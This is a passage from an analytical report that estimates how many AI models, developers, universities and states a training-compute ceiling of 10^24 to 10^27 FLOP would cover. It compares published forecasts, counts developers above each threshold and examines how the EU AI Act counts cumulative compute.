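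| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | about 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | no figure |
| 2029 | no forecast | no forecast | 235 (61–528) |

Epoch AI projects more models above 10^26 FLOP than Kumar and Manning do, even though it expects fewer near the frontier, because it projects faster growth in the largest training run. Kumar and Manning's medians imply a largest run of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. Epoch AI starts from 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which at its growth rate reaches about 8 × 10^27 by the start of 2027. Because the frontier is that far ahead in Epoch AI's projection, 10^26 FLOP is an ordinary size for a notable model by 2030.

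Kumar and Manning's forecast does not extend down to 10^24 FLOP, but their method allows a rough estimate. In their simulation, 46 models in 2024 are within 1.5 orders of magnitude of GPT-4o, or above about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the 19 that existed at the end of 2023 gives 65. If about 15 models a year are then added between 10^24 and 10^25, on top of those added above 10^25, the total reaches about 100 by the end of 2025, 150 by the end of 2026 and 265 by the end of 2028. These counts include only notable models, so the true numbers would be higher.

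### Which assumptions matter most

Kumar and Manning reran their simulation with different inputs. The results for 10^25 FLOP show which of their choices matter, and the 2024 column can be checked against the 24 models Epoch AI had counted by then.

| Input changed | Median for end of 2024 | Median for end of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 165 (103–306) |
| Historical growth rate gets a tenth of the weight | 20 | 150 (88–268) |
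| Historical growth rate gets half the weight | 26 | 195 (115–363) |
| Every share for the largest run equally likely | 23 | 137 (88–287) |
| Training takes 90% of compute, later 70% | 46 | 221 (132–380) |
| Smaller models get more compute (k of 0.5 to 0.7) | 19 | 359 (205–637) |

The growth rate makes surprisingly little difference to the projection. Raising the training share has a larger effect, but that version gives 46 models for 2024, nearly twice the number that existed, so its 2028 figure deserves little weight.

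Kumar and Manning assume that final training runs use 40 per cent of all compute, which may be higher than companies' actual share. Epoch AI compared three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took less than half of each company's research and development compute. At that ratio, final runs could reach 40 per cent of all compute only if research and development took more than 80 per cent of it. The 40 per cent assumption still works as a calibration because it reproduces the 2024 count, and the forecast would go wrong mainly if the true share changed faster than Kumar and Manning assume.

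The last row of the table matters most for a low ceiling. Kumar and Manning lowered k to correct for small models that never become notable. If k is 0.6, each band has about 2.5 times as many models as the band above it. This makes little difference near the frontier, but 10^25 FLOP is about three orders of magnitude below the largest run by 2028, so the lower k more than doubles the median. Kumar and Manning also tried a milder correction, but the table they print for it is identical to their table for the higher training share, so at least one of the two tables is probably a mistake.

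Both groups also tested their methods against past data. Kumar and Manning checked 24 historical counts for 2020 to 2023, and all of them fall inside their 90 per cent intervals. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they used data from the same years to set their input ranges. Epoch AI's researchers used data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024, and missed by five on average across the four highest compute levels. That error is acceptable, given that developers released about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP that year. The researchers extrapolated compute directly in this test, so the result does not validate their spending assumptions.

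### A line that moves with the frontier

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. For example, a regulator could look up the largest model every three months and apply its rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Their median estimate is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 per cent intervals ranging from 6 to 35. For a threshold half an order of magnitude below the largest run, the median is 6 to 8 a year.

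The median is stable because total compute cancels out of the calculation. If training compute quadruples, the largest run and the models near it also quadruple in size, so there is enough compute for the same number of models. Actual counts vary more. Developers released 19 notable models within an order of magnitude of the largest in 2021 and 11 in 2023, while the method's median was 9 for both years.

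A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far suits a regulator with a limited staff, which could plan for about four new models a quarter. It doesn't work as a ceiling, because once developers obey it, no one sets a new record and the threshold stops rising. With Grok 4 as the record, it would stay at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. States could instead raise the limit on a schedule, as Finke imagines, but the weapons argument calls for lowering it.

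### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Kumar and Manning's forecast held up well until mid-2025. The midpoint between their median forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 was 34 models above 10^25 FLOP and three or four above 10^26. Epoch AI listed 33 above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Their forecast used data only through 2023, apart from the size of the largest 2024 model, so this is a fair test, though over a short period.

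The same interpolation gives about 69 models above 10^25 FLOP and 20 above 10^26 by October 2026. Epoch AI's median for 10^26 would be about 25. Only three models, Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, have public estimates above 10^26 FLOP. That count equals the lower bound of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 and is well below their lower bound of 12 for the end of 2026.

Part of the gap may be a real slowdown. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, said the growth of pre-training, the initial training of a base model, had paused because companies had run out of chips while they waited for new data centres and because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Researchers at Epoch AI expected growth to resume with GPT-6, which they thought would need more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026,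 but Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run that month. If the largest run had grown four- to fivefold a year since GPT-4, it would have reached between 2.7 × 10^27 and 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP by then, at least five times the estimate for Grok 4.

Secrecy could explain the gap equally well, and the available evidence cannot show which explanation is right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, which limits what they could have trained but does not show how they divided that capacity between runs. Test scores don't help settle the question for reasoning models. Undisclosed compute therefore makes the check impossible above 10^26 FLOP.

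At 10^25 FLOP a partial check is still feasible, because some developers publish the size of their models. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), DeepSeek's paper on its V4 models, reports that the larger one, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the ceiling. Training on about 34 trillion tokens would have brought it to the ceiling, and post-training might push it over. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024, so DeepSeek's training compute has roughly tripled in a year and a half, much slower growth than either forecast assumes for the largest runs.

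Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in the coming months. The report does not list the models, but there is plenty of hardware to train that many. The five best-resourced AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle alone has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Under the assumptions in MIRI's draft, it could carry out almost 600 runs of 10^25 FLOP at once in 100 days. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP therefore depends much less on the supply of chips than on how many developers want to train one.

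Compute growth in the largest training runs may also slow as they approach a practical limit on length that hardly affects smaller runs. In another analysis, Epoch AI projects that the longest runs will reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which extra length makes little economic sense. If run length stopped growing, the growth rate in Epoch AI's median scenario would fall from 4.6-fold to about 4.1-fold a year.

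### How many runs a ceiling would prevent

None of these figures account for a ceiling. Epoch AI's researchers say they do not model how regulation would affect the number of models. Kumar and Manning note that rules could discourage companies from releasing models above a threshold, but they leave this effect out of their numbers. With a reporting threshold, the total would keep growing roughly as forecast. If developers obeyed a ceiling, the total would stop growing the day it took effect, and the training runs forecast for later years would not happen.

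If a ceiling takes effect at the start of 2027, the number of runs it would prevent by the end of 2028 is roughly the difference between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. The last column uses their version with more compute for smaller models.

| Ceiling | Models already above it | Runs prevented in 2027 and 2028 | Runs prevented if smaller models get more compute |
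|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 150 | about 120 | no figure |
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 | 88 | 253 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 | 57 | 92 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 | 25 | 25 |

In the main forecast, each tenfold cut in the ceiling prevents about 30 more runs over the two years, so a ceiling at 10^25 FLOP would prevent about three and a half times as many runs as one at 10^27. But the estimate for 10^25 is far less certain, because changing the assumption about small models nearly triples it. The same change makes no difference at 10^27, where almost every model is notable. If the forecasts are right about growth, a ceiling near 10^25 would probably prevent between 90 and 250 runs in its first two years.

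A ceiling would not eliminate all of these runs. A company that had planned a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would probably train a smaller model just under the limit instead. Runs would therefore cluster near the limit, where a factor-of-two error in an outsider's estimate could change whether a run looks legal. Some developers might also hurry to finish large runs before the ceiling took effect. The forecasts cover notable models from every country, so a ceiling could prevent this many runs only if it bound every state whose developers would otherwise carry them out.

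## Which firms, universities and states would be covered

By mid-2025, twelve developers based in four countries had trained a model with 10^25 FLOP or more, and none was a university. A ceiling at 10^24 FLOP would cover at least 27 developers in nine countries as of October 2026, including two projects led by three universities. The claim that a low ceiling would reach "dozens of firms, universities and states" is roughly right for firms at 10^24 FLOP, but wrong for universities and states at either level.

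### The twelve developers above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's list is organised by model, so counting developers requires grouping its 33 entries by who trained them. The table places each developer in the country where it is headquartered.

| Developer | Country | Models on the list | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | United States | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
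| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| xAI | United States | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Inflection AI | United States | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Mistral AI | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

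American companies trained 26 of the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alone trained 19. Errors in the estimates affect the number of developers less than the number of models, because OpenAI, for example, would stay on the list even if half of its entries were removed. Five developers have no estimate above 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so their margin over the ceiling is within the average error of the test-score method. Three of them (Inflection AI, Nvidia and Huawei) have high-precision entries and are fairly likely to belong on the list. The other two, Mistral and Aramco, have only low-precision entries and are the only developers from France and Saudi Arabia. The evidence for American and Chinese developers at this level is strong, but the evidence for all other countries comes from three models.

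A ceiling would affect Inflection AI much less than its place on the list of twelve suggests, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. The list could also be missing developers. Epoch AI could not rule out 22 models, including the video generator Kling, whose maker, the Chinese company Kuaishou, would be a thirteenth developer.

The number of countries covered depends on how models are assigned to countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses the locations of the authors' institutions, so one model can count for several countries. By that method, Google's Gemini models would probably add the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its head office. A company's headquarters better indicate which government could order it to stop training, although the government of the country where the chips are could do so too.

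### Developers that have probably crossed since

Alibaba probably passed 10^25 FLOP in September 2025. The company says it trained Qwen3-Max, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. Training on that much text takes more than 10^25 FLOP if the model uses more than 46 billion parameters per token, or 4.6 per cent of the total. That share isn't public. Qwen3-Max's training would exceed 10^25 FLOP if the model used the same share as DeepSeek-V3, about 5.5 per cent, but not if it used the same share as Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, which uses about 3.2 per cent.

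Microsoft is a stronger case. In August 2025 it announced that it had trained its MAI-1-preview model on about 15,000 H100s. Those chips would perform 10^25 operations in 16 days if they ran 16-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, or in 26 days at 30 per cent. Leading models now train for more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI, so Microsoft's run would have had to be unusually short to stay below the ceiling.

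DeepSeek may also have exceeded the ceiling, if post-training took V4-Pro over it. If all three developers did, the total would be 15, still in four countries.

Other developers have surely crossed 10^25 FLOP without publishing enough for anyone to tell. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 69 models above that level by October 2026. If developers still average 2.75 models each, as they did in mid-2025, that would mean 25 developers. That is probably too high, because the busiest companies release a growing number of models. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 of the 95 notable models Stanford HAI counts in 2025. A range of 15 to 25 developers is reasonable.

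The EU may eventually replace such estimates with an official count. Article 52 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*) requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. By default, this class includes every general-purpose model above the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold. The list would leave out models that nobody offers in Europe.

At 10^26 FLOP, the mid-2025 list has only two developers, xAI and, more speculatively, Anthropic, both American. Grok 4 added a third model, but it is also from xAI. The forecasts imply 20 to 25 models at this level by October 2026, or seven to nine developers at an average of 2.75 models each. OpenAI, Google and Meta are the obvious candidates to join the first two, which would make five, so five to nine developers is a fair estimate. No public FLOP figure confirms that any of those three has reached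 this level.

### Who joins at 10^24 FLOP

At least 15 more developers have used roughly 10^24 FLOP or more to train a model. Where the last column of the table says "size and data", the figure is calculated from the developer's published numbers using the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Developer | Country | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
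| Microsoft | United States | MAI-1-preview (2025) | probably over 10^25 | number of chips |
| Ai2 (nonprofit) | United States | OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 1.2 × 10^24 | size and data |
| EvolutionaryScale | United States | ESM3 (2024) | about 10^24 | developer's figure |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen2.5 72B (2024) | 7.9 × 10^24 | Epoch AI |
| 01.AI | China | Yi Lightning (2024) | just under 10^25 | Epoch AI |
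| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro (2026) | 9.4 × 10^24 | size and data |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10^24 | size and data |
| Tencent | China | Hunyuan-Large (2024) | 2.2 × 10^24 | size and data |
| LG AI Research | South Korea | EXAONE 3.5 32B (2024) | 1.2 × 10^24 | size and data |
| Preferred Networks | Japan | PLaMo-100B (2024) | 1.2 × 10^24 | size and data |
| National Institute of Informatics | Japan | LLM-jp-3 172B (2024) | 2.2 × 10^24 | size and data |
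| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Falcon 180B (2023) | 3.8 × 10^24 | size and data |
| MBZUAI (university) | United Arab Emirates | K2-V2 (2025) | 5.1 × 10^24 | size and data |
| ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | Switzerland | Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.7 × 10^24 | developer's figure |
| Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Spain | ALIA-40B (2025) | about 2 × 10^24 | size and data |

Together with the first twelve, this makes 27 developers, 21 of them companies. The number of Chinese developers rises from three to eight and the number of American ones from seven to ten. A 10^25 ceiling would therefore fall mostly on American companies, while a 10^24 ceiling would cover the two countries almost equally, at least by number of developers.

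The lower ceiling would also stop smaller models from companies that the higher one already covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 about 4 × 10^24.

Four entries (ESM3, OLMo 2, EXAONE 3.5 and PLaMo-100B) are within about a quarter of 10^24 FLOP, and their developers could have complied with a ceiling there by training on slightly less data. ESM3 matters more to the weapons argument than its size suggests, because biologists use it to design proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) puts its training compute at 10^24 FLOP and argues that the European Commission could regulate it as a high-risk general-purpose model anyway because of its capabilities. A ceiling at 10^24, unlike one at 10^25, would start to cover biology models.

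The table is a minimum, because it includes only developers that published enough to place them or that Epoch AI has placed. India has no entry, since no Indian developer appears to have published figures that put a model above the line. Baidu, Ant Group and MiniMax are also missing but probably belong on the list. All three are among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI credits with the most notable models in 2025. A model that uses 24 billion parameters per token passes 10^24 FLOP after training on seven trillion tokens, about half as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on, and large Chinese models now commonly have more than 24 billion active parameters. Adding these three would bring the total to 30 developers, 24 of them companies.

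Developers had probably trained 100 to 130 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. At 2.75 models per developer, that gives an upper estimate of 36 to 47 developers. The true average at this level could be higher, because the big companies train many mid-sized models, or lower, because small developers may train only one. A total of 30 to 50 developers seems likely in October 2026.

Regulators' records suggest a similar number of companies, although they don't sort them by compute. In August 2026 the European Commission sent formal questions to more than 30 AI companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That count excludes companies that had already published one. In the same month AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported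 39 published summaries and estimated that another 20 models lacked one. But the duty to publish starts far below 10^24 FLOP. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model that took 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP and states that it counts as a general-purpose model under the Act. The EU figures show that dozens of companies offer such models, but some of them would fall below either ceiling.

### Universities and public institutions

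Three universities have led training runs above 10^24 FLOP, all after the mid-2025 counts. In September 2025 ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, released Apertus with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The project's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), estimates the compute at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and the main run at about six million GPU-hours. It also estimates that the same run could take about 90 days on 4,096 chips with the system fully set up.

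At that rate, the same chips would need about 134 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. The Swiss project is below the higher ceiling because its leaders stopped at 15 trillion tokens, and an existing public supercomputer could take the next version over it. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers adapted that machine, which was designed for scientific simulation. They had to rebuild much of the software, and other public centres can now copy what they did.

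The other university is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Its researchers report in *K2-V2* (2025) that they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 12.25 trillion tokens, which comes to 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), an earlier 65-billion-parameter model in the same series took about 35 per cent less compute than Meta's Llama 2 70B. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on two trillion tokens, so the earlier K2 model took around 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the 10^24 line. MBZUAI may also have crossed the line with Jais 2 70B, an Arabic-focused model it helped to build (*Jais 2*, 2026). A model of that size passes 10^24 FLOP after 2.4 trillion tokens.

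In September 2026 MBZUAI released K2-Horizon, a family of six models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the largest has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23.6 billion per token. Pre-training it on 15.1 trillion tokens took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A 32-billion-parameter model took twice as much, because it uses all of its parameters for every token and was trained on 22 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model, meant for consumer hardware, took almost exactly 10^24 FLOP, including a later training stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens. A 10^24 ceiling would therefore block the first two models, and whether it blocked the third would be open to dispute. Pre-training all six models took about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a 10^25 ceiling would permit the whole family even if inspectors added the runs together.

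Both universities train in stages, which raises the question of what counts as one run. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Swiss team continued training the 70-billion-parameter model on another two trillion tokens. At the original project's FLOP per token, that took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP and brought the total to 7.6 × 10^24. If a ceiling counted the total across stages, five or six trillion more tokens would bring Apertus to 10^25.

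MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models is stricter still. The second stage of Apertus used nine times that amount. Smaller projects that never train a model from scratch exceed the limit too. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two "sovereign AI" models built by further training existing ones, gives 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger and 1.6 × 10^23 for the smaller. Both would be legal under a plain 10^24 ceiling but not under MIRI's rule. There seems to be no count of developers who work this way, but they are probably numerous, since anyone can start from a downloaded model.

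These public projects barely appear in academic tallies. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of 2025's notable models to industry, five to industry-academic collaborations, and one to academia alone. It credits Europe with two, one from France and one from the United Kingdom, so Apertus, which is Swiss, cannot be among them. It also lists Tsinghua University with four notable models and the University of Illinois with three, but mostly as partners in someone else's project, so the totals depend heavily on whether partners are counted. Researchers from six Swiss universities contributed to Apertus 1.5, but a ban would affect one project and one supercomputer.

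### What it means for a state to be covered

In five of the nine states in the two tables, a public body or state-owned company trained a model: the federal universities in Switzerland, MBZUAI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, the National Institute of Informatics in Japan, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in Spain, and the mostly state-owned oil company Aramco in Saudi Arabia. A 10^24 ceiling would require these governments to end a programme of their own. A 10^25 ceiling would require this only of Saudi Arabia, and only if Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for Aramco is right.

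The United States, China, France, South Korea and Japan host private developers, and some of these governments also pay for part of the work, as Japan's did when it subsidised the computing power for Preferred Networks' PLaMo-100B. These states would have to forbid companies from doing training runs that are legal and profitable. That requires domestic law as well as a treaty.

Some developers span several states. MBZUAI (2026) presented K2 Think V2, a reasoning model built on K2-V2, as a milestone for the UAE's technological sovereignty, but one of the model's three developers was the American chip maker Cerebras. According to the technology site tbreak, the MBZUAI institute that trains the K2 models has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. If one government issued an order against it, the institute might move its next run to another office.

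The other 184 members of the United Nations have no known developer above 10^24 FLOP. Their companies and citizens use models that others trained, and a ceiling would not forbid anything they do now, though it would deny them better models later. They would still have to join. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must extend to every country, because development would otherwise continue wherever the rules did not apply. This is as true of a ceiling at 10^27 as of one at 10^24, so the number of signatories does not measure how broad a ceiling is. The level of the ceiling does affect how many signatories have something to shut down.

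Some states plan to train models but have not yet done so. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examines whether Brazil and Mexico could train their own, and takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the scale of DeepSeek-V3, as the minimum for a model good enough for national use. A 10^25 ceiling would allow a training run of that size, and a 10^24 ceiling would forbid it. Most governments could afford the hardware, since about 700 H100s could do the work in 100 days at half of peak speed and would cost about $25 million at $36,000 each. Many projects that governments call sovereign are much smaller, and both ceilings would allow them. EngGPT2, for example, used 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

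### Where "dozens" holds

In the table below, "counted" figures are totals of named models or developers, although the compute of many of those models is itself an estimate. "Estimated" figures are forecasts or extrapolations.

| | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 100–130 (estimated, mid-2025) | 33 (counted, mid-2025); about 69 (estimated, October 2026) | 2 (counted, mid-2025); 20–25 (estimated, October 2026) |
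| Developers of all kinds | 27 (counted, October 2026); 30–50 (estimated, October 2026) | 12 (counted, mid-2025); 15–25 (estimated, October 2026) | 2 (counted, mid-2025); 5–9 (estimated, October 2026) |
| Universities leading a run | 0 (counted, mid-2025); 3 (counted, October 2026) | 0 (counted, mid-2025) | 0 (counted, mid-2025) |
| Countries with a developer | 9 (counted, October 2026) | 4 (counted, mid-2025) | 1 (counted, mid-2025) |

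If "dozens" means at least 24, the claim holds for firms at 10^24 FLOP. Baidu, Ant Group and MiniMax would bring the 21 named companies to 24, and there must be others that publish nothing. At 10^25 the claim was false in mid-2025, when there were exactly 12 firms, and it is probably still false. It could become true of firms in 2027, because Kumar and Manning's median of 77 models at the end of 2026 would mean about 28 developers if each still averaged 2.75 models. A frontier-only ceiling at 10^26 would not bind dozens of firms on any of these estimates.

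The claim does not hold for universities at any level. The evidence supports at most three at 10^24 FLOP, or seven counting the other Swiss institutions that contributed to Apertus 1.5. Universities train many models, but nearly all are far smaller.

States come closer, with nine at 10^24, but that number would still have to nearly triple to reach two dozen. Brazil, Mexico and others that want their own models could add to it within a few years if nothing stopped them. "Dozens" could also mean the combined total of firms, universities and states. That total is 33 at 10^24 (21 firms, three universities and nine states), which does amount to dozens, but only 16 at 10^25.

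## Training runs missing from the public counts

The counts so far cover only models that developers released or announced. A ceiling would forbid every run above it, including experiments, failed runs and models that never leave the company. At 10^25 FLOP, these unreleased runs could outnumber the models that developers release each year, although nobody outside the companies knows how many there are. The rule for counting post-training could matter even more. If a treaty adds the base model's compute to that of each later version, a student who fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B for two weeks would break a 10^25 ceiling, because the base model already exceeds it.

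### Where the rest of the compute goes

A developer's final training run produces the released model. The earlier comparison of three companies' research and development (R&D) compute uses estimates from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The OpenAI figures come from press reports of documents the company showed to investors.

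| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Remainder | Runs of 10^25 FLOP the remainder would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion | about 120 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million | about 5 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million | about 3 |

The last column applies Denain and Wu's cost formula:

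cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of the chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 18.7 million chip-hours on H100s working at 15 per cent of peak speed, and costs about $37 million at $2 per chip-hour. Fifteen per cent is the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu assume for ordinary training. This low figure suits experiments, which leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

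Developers spend only part of the remainder on large runs. They also use it for small experiments, basic research and synthetic data, which is training material that models generate. But some experiments have to be large because, as Epoch AI points out, developers need to test whether a new algorithm still works at scale.

OpenAI's accounts suggest that much of the remainder went to training of some kind. According to Epoch AI, the company attributed $3 billion of its 2024 compute spending to training and about $2 billion to research. Final runs cost roughly $500 million, so about $2.5 billion of the spending labeled training went to something else, enough for 67 runs of 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, and the accounts included projections for the last quarter of 2024. Still, it would be surprising if none of that money went to unreleased runs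 above 10^25 FLOP.

The newest disclosure comes from Anthropic, which spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to the filing for its planned share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts spending on training, research and internal use at $5.93 billion or more. That is more in six months than OpenAI spent on research and development compute in all of 2024. The disclosure is less informative than earlier ones, though, because Anthropic does not say how it divides the money between training and research.

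### Trial runs, failures and internal models

Before a developer commits tens of thousands of chips for months, it trains smaller versions of the planned model to find problems. Epoch AI's researchers call these "derisking runs" and leave them out of their estimates of final runs. Developers don't publish the sizes of these runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. A mid-range cluster of 70,000 H100s would take 11 days to perform 10^25 operations at 15 per cent of peak speed, so a two-week trial on it would exceed a 10^25 ceiling.

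The number of chips the companies use gives a rough upper limit on the number of uncounted runs. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. If half of that capacity went to research and development, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, and nine-tenths of that half went to something other than final runs, that nine-tenths would be enough for about 1,300 runs of 10^25 FLOP a year at 15 per cent of peak speed.

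If 1 per cent of this compute went into runs of that size, the five developers would carry out 13 a year, and at 10 per cent they would carry out 130. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2026 is 32 newly released models above 10^25 FLOP. Given OpenAI's accounts, 10 per cent does not seem too high, but there is no direct evidence for either percentage. Smaller developers would add few runs, since all the remaining compute at Z.ai or MiniMax would be enough for only a handful.

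Failed and abandoned runs also use some of this compute. If Meta had abandoned Llama 4 Behemoth before announcing it, the run would be missing from the public record. A 10^25 ceiling would cover almost any failed run at the frontier, because a run planned at the size of Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) passes 10^25 after 2 per cent of its work. There is no published failure rate, but if developers abandoned one such run for every four models they released, there would be eight abandoned runs in 2026.

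Models that companies train only for their own use are probably fewer. Denain and Wu think OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai probably either released their largest models in 2025 or built their unreleased commercial models by adding a little training to the same base. One or two extra base runs a year at each of the five biggest developers would add five to ten runs to the annual count.

European law would reveal only some of these models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treats a model used internally as placed on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. The AI Act exempts models that a company is still using for research or prototyping.

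### One model or several

Epoch AI counts one model for each new base run, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1, which DeepSeek made by post-training V3, count as one. Epoch AI's researchers chose this rule because post-trained versions are numerous and hard to track, though they accept that some are important in their own right. Kumar and Manning warn that their forecast may be too low if regulation also covers companies that modify existing models.

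Most post-training runs have used less than 10^25 FLOP on their own. Epoch AI's researchers assumed that post-training OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used to train the base model, presumably GPT-4o or its smaller version. They estimated that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so post-training it would have taken between 3.8 × 10^23 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and only the top of that range exceeds the ceiling.

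This will change as base models grow. For a base model the size of Grok 4, a post-training run that uses 2 per cent of the original training compute takes 10^25 FLOP.

A treaty could instead count cumulatively, adding the base model's compute to that of everything built on it. Epoch AI's researchers list six products from a single year that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o: o1-preview, o1, a preview of o3, an image generator, a model that operates a computer, and a search tool. Counted cumulatively, all six exceed 10^25 FLOP before any post-training. If each of the 32 base models forecast for 2026 had two later versions, cumulative counting would add 64 models to that year's total. With six versions each, it would add 192.

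The choice of rule matters most for a base model just below the ceiling. For example, a developer might train one with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then use another 4 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Counting rule | Compute that counts | Above a 10^25 ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Each run separately | 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 | No |
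| New base runs only | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Cumulative | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

Under the cumulative rule, the developer has to stop halfway through the reinforcement learning, after 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the base model predated the agreement, MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would stop the developer after a fortieth of the planned reinforcement learning.

If the developer runs the reinforcement learning three times from the same base, to make a chatbot, a programming assistant and a mathematics model, it has carried out four training runs, each legal when counted separately. If the compute used to train the base is added to each model's total, all three models are illegal. This cumulative method counts the base three times, and the developer has performed only 2 × 10^25 operations in all.

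The rule has a different effect under a 10^24 ceiling because the original base run and its reinforcement learning each exceed the ceiling. Counting them separately gives two violations, while counting them cumulatively gives one model. Cumulative counting therefore adds the most to the count when the ceiling is just above the size of common base models. For a 10^25 ceiling, one such model is DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

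### The European rule on cumulative compute

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP already applies to cumulative compute. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run starts, whether before or after release, as part of the same model. The developer in the example would have one model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and would have to notify the Commission. The three specialised versions might not count as three models, since the Commission does not treat stages of development as separate models.

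The Commission counts any compute that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer generates private synthetic data, it must count the compute used to generate every sample, including those it discards. If it starts from existing parameters, it must add the compute used to train them.

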